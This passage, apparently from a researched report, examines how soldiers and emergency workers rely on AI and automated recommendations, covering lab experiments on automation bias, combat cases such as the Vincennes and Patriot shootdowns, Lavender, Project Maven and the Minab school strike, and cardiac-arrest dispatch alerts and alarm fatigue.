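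The researchers measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
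| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages for following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are shares of all the rounds analysed, like the pathologists' 7%. When the advice was wrong, people followed it about twice as often as those percentages suggest. The estimated rate from the researchers' statistical model is 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

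On this measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. The two groups appear equally likely to reject correct advice, but that result is doubtful because the researchers seem to have counted some agreements as rejections. The paper describes using only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer. However, each cadet had five easy rounds and the AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 520 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

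A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or about 258, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If cadets were right as often as in practice, the AI was confirming a correct answer in about 199 of the 229. That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 6% of all the rounds analysed. The same calculation for the comparison group gives about 304, or 19%. These are rough estimates, because the practice images were clearer and had no time limit. Part of the gap would also exist simply because cadets made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. Still, the matching figures of about 45% are weak evidence that cadets and civilians were equally unwilling to accept help.

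Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers. Cadets who had done well in practice had good reason to be confident.

Skill may also explain part of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. Cadets got about three in four of the practice images right, while the comparison group did barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, along with age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, and the difference between the groups remained. But five practice images are a crude measure of skill, and they can't show whether cadets tried harder in the later rounds.

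The groups also differed in other ways. The comparison group came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aeroplane doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first reason is fair, but the second is harder to accept, since chatbots became common in those three years and the researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to this exposure.

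### Can training explain the difference?

The West Point experiment didn't include any training for the cadets, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as good news about training. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions probably helped, but say they can't definitively prove it. The academy also selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from other young people before they arrived.

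One result counts somewhat against the idea that knowledge of AI protected them. Once the researchers had accounted for which group a person belonged to, neither AI background nor general attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI had made the difference, people who knew more about it would probably have made fewer of these mistakes, unless the lessons taught something that the survey's questions didn't cover.

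Cadets changed their answer more often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they had described it as still in testing (4.6%). In the comparison group, the two rates were nearly equal (11.7% and 11.4%). A commander would presumably want officers to consider how well a system has been tested, so the cadets' response to these descriptions is the best evidence that their trust was well judged. But the descriptions didn't predict accuracy in the experiment, because advisers described either way were right equally often. Cadets also treated AI and human advisers almost alike.

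Cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but they were also more likely to call it dangerous and less likely to think it more accurate than people. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) investigated what shapes American servicemembers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. But attitudes didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the aircraft task, so research of this kind may reveal little about what soldiers would do with an actual recommendation.

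### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) comes closer to a real targeting decision. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed simulated targets using intelligence from either the AI or human analysts, so the researchers could see whether the source changed the decision.

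Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a machine, the opposite of what critics of military AI expect. The gap was largest when the strike would cause extensive harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers describe this as strong evidence of algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias.

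This experiment had many participants, and they were the most relevant of those in any of the experiments. The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence against rubber-stamping, because the experiment compared two sources of advice rather than comparing the soldiers' decisions with the right ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70% of those that an AI proposes, while careful reviewers would approve only 50% of either. The soldiers trust the machine less than they trust people, but they still approve too many of its proposals. If the machine is less reliable than the analysts, approving fewer of its strikes would be appropriate reliance, not aversion. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which strikes participants should have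 approved, and people may disagree about that when civilians are at risk.

The choice of comparison also helps explain why other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. They let an AI sway their judgement even though the researchers had told them its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong. The advice was in fact random. Colin Holbrook, who led the work, concluded that people should consistently doubt AI.

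This result is compatible with the Israeli one, because someone can give an AI's advice too much weight and give a human analyst's advice even more. The drone experiments tested whether advice influenced people at all, and since the advice was random, any influence was too much. The Israeli experiments tested whether a machine's advice influenced people more than a person's advice did.

People's preference for a human or AI adviser may also depend on what they know about the adviser. In the nine-country survey, people were most likely to switch when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Israeli personnel presumably see intelligence officers as trained professionals, so the preference for human intelligence in *Black Box Warfare* might not hold if the human analyst were inexperienced.

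### Does advice make soldiers feel less responsible?

Approval rates don't show how operators think about their own part in a decision. If they regard a strike as the machine's choice, they may check it less carefully. Salatino's group at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels has studied this by asking people how responsible they feel.

In the experiment with time limits, Salatino and colleagues put 36 cadets and officers in the role of a drone operator who could attack a group of enemies or hold back. Some scenarios had a clear answer, because an attack carried no risk to civilians or because there was no good reason to attack. In the "moral" scenarios, an attack would eliminate enemies but could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds. In half the conditions, an AI made a recommendation after they read the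 scenario and before they decided. They then saw an image of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 1.8% of those where it clearly was not, and in about 60% of the moral ones. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make participants rely on the AI and so change their decisions, but they report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked.

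Participants felt slightly less responsible with the AI than without it, averaging 69.1 rather than 75.2 on a 200-point scale. They also felt slightly less responsible with a 4-second limit (70.8) than with a 15-second limit (73.3). In the moral scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance, and participants still felt largely responsible for what they had done.

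A slightly lower rating of responsibility may be accurate, since someone who received advice did share the decision to some extent. It would be more worrying if the people who felt less responsible also checked less or accepted more errors, but the experiment didn't test for this. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of haste as evidence that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. A simpler explanation is that people feel less responsible for a choice they had no time to think about, whether or not a machine was involved.

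In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets also played drone operators, but with two AIs that behaved differently. They said they felt less responsible with both. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who brings something about, rose in morally difficult situations. People's ratings of their own responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly they experience a decision as their own.

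*Split-Second Decisions*, the group's later preprint, tested for over-reliance directly by including AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. Participants followed more bad recommendations with the AI, and time pressure didn't increase this effect. This is the clearest sign of automation bias in any of the military experiments, because participants had the information they needed to reject the advice. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under time pressure, but seem to have adjusted their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake. Perhaps operators remember that the decision is theirs when a suggestion is plainly bad. If so, wrong advice that looks reasonable would be more dangerous.

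### What happens outside the laboratory

These experiments show that soldiers neither accept whatever a machine recommends nor refuse its help on principle, which rules out the simplest version of both fears. It is unclear how far this applies to a unit choosing targets in a war.

Cadets may be poor substitutes for experienced officers. For *Split-Second Decisions*, researchers asked five officers to rate 128 situations, which yielded 55 morally demanding ones. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of these, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have. According to *Split-Second Decisions*, the officers chose to attack only 20% of the time, whereas participants in the experiment by Salatino and colleagues attacked in about 60% of the moral scenarios. If both studies used the same scenarios, as the matching number of 15 suggests, the participants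 were far more willing to attack than the officers. The time limits or the way the scenarios were shown could explain part of the difference.

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and it's hard to say whether real stakes would make people trust the AI more or less. The Israeli participants became more wary of the AI as the hypothetical harm to civilians grew, which suggests that real harm would make soldiers even more careful. But an operator under fire also has to fear the consequences of doing nothing, and might welcome a recommendation that seems to settle the matter. Participants also know that researchers will examine their choices, which could make them more careful than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

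The number of decisions matters too. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day. An officer reviewing fifty recommendations a day would have much less time and attention for each than someone classifying ten aircraft for a survey. Disputed wartime press reports describe operators doing this kind of work and approving targets in as little as 20 seconds.

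A long deployment would also give operators time to get used to a system that is usually right. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and some of the advice in the later Brussels study was obviously wrong. An armed force would be unlikely to field a system that bad. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen an aid fail checked it less, so brief experiments with a poor adviser may well understate how often soldiers would follow a good system's rare mistakes. This seems the most serious limitation, because automation bias is most likely to develop during long use of a reliable system.

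Most of the experiments also offered only two answers. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, criticises earlier work for relying on brief encounters and on dilemmas that allowed no compromise. A real commander may be able to delay a strike, ask for another source or choose a smaller weapon. Soldiers who distrust a recommendation might take one of these options instead of rejecting it, and a yes-or-no experiment can't measure how often they would.

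Finally, these experiments tested individuals, while soldiers work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could use its standard procedures to instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who then approves a bad target may have no automation bias, and may even have doubted the recommendation. The mistake would come from the senior officers who set the procedure, and better training for the operator would do little to prevent another.

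## What happened when armed forces used such systems in combat?

Armed forces have fought with automated aids for decades, so their decisions in combat can be compared with the experiments. Official inquiries into three air-defence shootdowns, one in 1988 and two in 2003, reconstructed what the machine displayed and how the crew responded. There is much less evidence from Gaza, Somalia and Iran, where software has helped people choose targets. It consists mostly of accounts from unnamed sources, official denials and an investigation that the Pentagon has not published.

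### The airliner that seemed to dive

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system tracked many ships and aircraft at once and showed them on the crew's consoles. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

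The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the sequence from the ship's data tapes. Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away and correctly showed it climbing from then on. It could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out.

About three minutes into the flight, a crew member checked the airliner's transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with a code, and saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew member had selected the airliner on the screen, but the equipment kept picking up replies from the airport because no one changed a separate setting by hand for almost 90 seconds. The crew's screens now showed the airliner as an F-14.

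Captain William Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, while also directing the fight against the gunboats. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. The captain's air-warfare adviser asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had not detected any radar signals from a fighter.

When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. It was still climbing, as the petty officer's own readout would have shown. The adviser passed the report on to Rogers without looking at the readout on the console in front of him. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

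Lack of time doesn't fully explain this mistake. Rogers had less than a minute for the final decision, but General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's readout would have shown the climb. The investigators, drawing on advice from Navy medical staff, suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they face an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Some participants in the life-support experiments made a similar mistake when they opened the right readings but didn't take them in.

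Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. The case is the opposite of automation bias in that the machine's altitude data were right and the crew acted on something else. But it isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion, since nobody seems to have considered the data and decided not to believe them. The adviser said of the colleagues he had worked with that he "had no reason to doubt them".

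The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He added that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Correct altitude data would therefore not have proved that it was an airliner, but they would have given Rogers a reason to doubt that it was attacking. Fogarty's report called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

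*The Fog of War*, a later US Navy history, suggests that the Aegis system's numbering of aircraft helped mislead the crew, who had not simply disregarded correct data. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number. When Rogers asked about the approaching aircraft, he used the number 4474, and the crew answered correctly that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. But by then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet. This may not explain everything, since the 1988 investigation attributes the reports of a descent mainly to one petty officer, who kept repeating them as the aircraft came closer.

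Meanwhile, the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had concluded from his ship's radar that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. According to the US Navy, he didn't pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. So trust in the machine did contribute to the disaster, though on the Sides rather than the Vincennes.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone, but Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure, a mild rebuke that carried no punishment, for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation, and no individual was punished. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, in effect admitting that the design could have been better.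 According to the encyclopaedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer twice classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, and both times the operators believed the classification.

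On 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They checked for a transponder reply, got none and fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

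The battery crew's check for a transponder reply could hardly have exposed the error, because the lack of a reply was already one of the features the computer used to recognise a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of transponder query that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of what else was in the air.

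The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had also followed their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire. The board listed those rules among the causes, along with the computer's classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have.

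The second shootdown involved more people. On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. These reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to the military's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

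Three matching reports are strong confirmation only if their sources can fail independently. If the same software misreads the same flight path in two batteries, the second report adds almost no evidence. The summary didn't explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile, so it's unclear how far the reports in this case shared a source of error.

The army had reason to expect such errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an assessment by Army Research Laboratory staff, who read the inquiries, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. Crews practised routine drills more than judgement. Hawley attributes part of the overconfidence in Patriot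 to its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. He also warns against blaming the operators too much, because concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions behind these failures years earlier.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise reported that Patriot's operators were trained to trust its largely automatic software. The board thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

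Those numbers show that a system can seem accurate and still be dangerous. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. But American units fired on only 11 supposed missiles during the campaign, so the two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and at that ratio even very rare misclassifications make up a large share of the alarms a crew acts on.

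The other nine engagements were correct, against two mistaken ones. On that record, firing on the basis of Patriot's classifications was worthwhile unless a mistaken shot was more than 4.5 times as harmful as letting a missile through. The coalition expected chemical warheads, so a commander might well have accepted that risk. However, all nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. Hawley records only one engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile, and the target was the Tornado. One case proves little, but it suggests that crews needed separate reliability figures for each kind of alarm.

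According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the military neither charged nor disciplined anyone. It disciplined no one over the F/A-18 either. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young operators responsible.

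The Vincennes crew might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted their computer's altitude data more, while the crews that shot down the two jets might have held fire if they had doubted their computers' classifications more. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have made one of these errors more likely. The Vincennes crew needed to look at evidence they already had, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing that could have contradicted the computer. Telling that crew to be vigilant would have done little without better communications or more time.

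### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, which his sources said marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. Early in the war in Gaza, according to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why someone was listed or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

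Officers may have checked the system less carefully over time. A source called "B.", whom Common Dreams quotes from the same investigation, said that officers at first checked the machine for errors but at some point came to rely on it. According to Ynetnews, the sources said the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was right 90% of the time.

If the reported 10% error rate held for everyone Lavender marked, about 100 of every 1,000 names would be mistakes. Checking whether the target was a man would catch a mistake only when the system had marked a woman. A reviewer who spent much longer than 20 seconds on that check would not catch many more errors, so the short review time is only part of the problem.

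All of this evidence comes from very few people. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and that the Guardian's story used the accounts they had given Abraham, so the two publications don't independently confirm each other. Only one of the six officers gave the 20-second figure. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts.

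The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It adds that the commander must assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike, and that a person's inclusion in the database can't be the sole basis for treating them as a target.

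These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but less clearly about what happened to the people it marked, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they say they did. An army can require an independent examination while an overworked unit only glances at each target. The 20 seconds could also cover just one step, with more review afterwards. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and asked whether anyone properly analysed and vetted the targets after the machine's initial screening.

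Neither side has changed its position much since. +972 Magazine's later article *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* repeats the main claims and quotes Ben Saul, a United Nations human-rights expert, who says that overreliance on such systems gives the destruction of Gaza a veneer of rationality. In its October 2026 update, the IDF still calls the reports that its tools select targets autonomously and contribute to unlawful strikes "completely false".

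Records of how reviewers used Lavender would do more to settle the matter than further statements, but the public has no figures on how many names they rejected. If about one in ten names was wrong, effective reviewers should have rejected roughly 100 in every 1,000. A rejection rate close to zero would strongly suggest rubber-stamping, whatever the rules required. A rate near 10% would make the IDF's account much more credible, provided the reviewers rejected the right names.

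Kahn and colleagues raised the possibility that an armed force's own procedures lead personnel to trust an algorithm too much. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender may be an example. The IDF denies that such a procedure existed, so its statements don't identify anyone who should answer for it.

### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite video and images. The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which shows these and other data on one screen. Shabibi (2026) investigates Maven's early use in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

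One strike in the investigation shows how a correct detection can contribute to a terrible decision. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said the three people inside were farm workers on their way home. He lost an arm, and both his companions died.

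As far as the account shows, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to judge who was in it and whether they were a threat. A tool that points out something new during a raid may make that judgement more urgent without helping the commander to make it. Shabibi doesn't say what else the commander could check or how long there was to decide. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so for years no one outside the military could ask whether the software had played a role.

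According to Manson's reporting, the military also introduced Maven at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after more than a decade of American raids and drone strikes there. The investigation concludes that civilian harm rose after the introduction of AI and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it. The second conclusion is safer because the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that didn't. They can compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, but much else may have changed, including the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the quality of casualty records.

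Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military carries out 10 strikes in a year and kills 5 civilians. The next year it uses AI, carries out 40 strikes and kills 12. Civilian deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. If AI had nothing to do with the extra strikes, it may have made the campaign safer. If the military could only carry out the extra strikes because AI found targets faster, AI may have increased the total harm while making each strike more accurate. Casualty counts alone can't settle which happened, because the answer also depends on why the military struck more often.

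Conditions in Somalia make the comparison harder still. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. If the military was already less restrained there, that could account for some of the harm. But a new targeting tool may also do the most damage in such a place. The investigation is weak evidence that Maven caused the rise, but it gives good reason to demand records from the Pentagon, which has the data to test its own claims about accuracy.

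### The school in Minab

Maven was used on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Newsweek puts the number of children killed at about 120, while other reports say at least 123, with total deaths between 150 and 175.

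The Pentagon investigated the strike but, according to Newsweek, had not released its findings by 26 November. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed by the Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July.

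Press reports about the cause rely on officials who have seen some of this work. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased internal review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline overstates this, because AI was one of several causes the officials gave and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

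The companies have said little that would settle the question. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if the officials are right about overreliance. In 1988, Aegis worked as designed, but people misused the information it gave them. If the imagery was out of date, a system could also process it correctly and still present a school as a legitimate target.

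Anthropic's large language model, Claude, was reportedly running in Maven at the time. In June, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026). His statement about human control does not cover what that person could see or how long they had. His uncertainty about Claude's role suggests that a developer may be unable to explain what its model contributed to a strike, which makes the military's records even more important.

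The public still doesn't know what Maven displayed for the target at Minab, who approved it, what evidence they could check or whether anyone was in a hurry. Until the Pentagon answers these questions, it's too early to say whether the strike was an AI failure or an ordinary intelligence failure, and it may well have been both.

### A thousand targets in a day

A day has 1,440 minutes, so 1,000 targets leave one reviewer 1.4 minutes for each, without any breaks. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes each. In general,

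minutes per review = (reviewers on duty × 1,440) / (targets to review × reviews per target).

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, only the 1,000 targets in 24 hours come from the reporting on Iran.

| Arrangement | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| One reviewer on duty | 1.4 |
| Twenty reviewers on duty | 29 |
| Twenty reviewers in two 12-hour shifts, so ten on duty | 14 |
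| Ten on duty, with two people reviewing each target separately | 7 |
| Ten on duty and two reviews each, but 800 targets vetted before the war | 36 |

The number of targets alone therefore doesn't show whether the reviews were careful or superficial. Even a large staff can approve each target in seconds. At the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza, one person could get through 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours.

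To judge the real case, one would need to know how many people reviewed targets at a time, how many separate reviews each target received and how long these took. One would also need to know how many proposals the reviewers rejected and how many targets the military had vetted before the war. Even then, averages could be misleading, because a crew may have minutes to strike a moving missile launcher, while planners could have spent hours examining a fixed building weeks earlier.

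A school is a fixed building, so the pace of the first day may have mattered less at Minab than how recently the site had been properly checked. If planners had approved the target in advance using old images, the reviewers on the day might have seen little reason to question it. More time would have helped only if they used it to get a recent image or ask someone who knew the area. A reviewer who spent 29 minutes looking at the same outdated image would probably still have approved the strike.

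## How do emergency and protection services use machine recommendations?

Civilian emergency services can study their own decisions in ways armed forces seldom can. For example, a dispatch centre can show an alert on some calls, hide it on others and later check a medical registry to see who was ill. There is less evidence on wildfires, floods and earthquakes, where much of the research tests how well models predict rather than how people use the predictions.

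These kinds of work also differ in how much time people have and in what a mistake costs.

| Work | Time budget | Machine's output | Who can override it | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac-arrest call | Seconds to a few minutes | An alert | The dispatcher | Chest compressions start late or never | A needless ambulance and physician |
| Choosing which waiting patient gets an ambulance | Minutes | A mark on the patient at highest risk | The dispatcher, after consulting nurses | The sicker patient waits longer | The same, since one patient must wait |
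| Wildfire detection | Minutes | A flagged image | Staff who check the image | The fire grows before crews arrive | A wasted look or a wasted trip |
| Flood warning | Hours to days | A forecast | The official who issues the warning | People stay in the water's path | A needless evacuation |
| Earthquake warning | Seconds | An automatic alert | Nobody, in practice | People don't take cover | A brief disruption |
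| Child-protection call | Long enough to look through records | A risk score | The call worker, sometimes with a supervisor | A child stays in danger | An investigation of a family that didn't need one |

### Why a better detector barely helped

In the Copenhagen trial, the model found more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, yet dispatchers recognised only slightly more of the flagged arrests with its alerts (93.1%) than without them (90.5%).

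An alert can improve recognition only when the model catches a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise miss, and there were few of those. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial around the 10-point difference they had found between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert.

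*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* summarises a later analysis of the Copenhagen model's errors, which often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Such calls probably mislead dispatchers too, because they and the model rely on the same words.

The alerts could have saved little time, because dispatchers who couldn't see them recognised the arrest an average of 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Those who could see them took an average of 20 seconds. Recognising an arrest also did not always lead to instructions for chest compressions. Dispatchers recognised more than 90% of arrests in both groups, but gave instructions in only 64.8% of those with alerts and 61.9% of those without.

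Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt an alert that contradicted them, because only about 3% of such alerts were right. Obeying them all would have meant about 28 needless full responses for each extra arrest recognised. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained dispatchers more to improve compliance, and an ambulance service may well want that despite the false alarms.

The alerts in the trial may still be useful. A rough calculation from its figures gives a 95% range from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, and a gain of 7 points would have prevented most of the misses. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so learning from the alerts may have helped them do better on calls without them. The potential benefit is large, since up to 25% of cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence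 in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

### Alarm fatigue

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Even an accurate system can cause alarm fatigue if the event it is designed to detect is rare.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 emergency calls, 100 concern a cardiac arrest. The software flags 85% of the arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of the other calls unflagged (its specificity). It therefore wrongly flags 3% of the 9,900 other calls, or 297.

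| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardiac arrest** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| **Something else** | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 382 | 9,618 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 9,688 calls, or 96.9%, but 78% of its alerts are false. (Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of the calls.)

If dispatchers would recognise nine in ten of the flagged cardiac arrests without the alert, as they did in Copenhagen, about 8 of the 382 alerts point to an arrest they would have missed. A dispatcher might see nearly 50 alerts for each one.

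In general, if *b* is the share of calls that concern an arrest, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, then

share of alerts that are true = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)).

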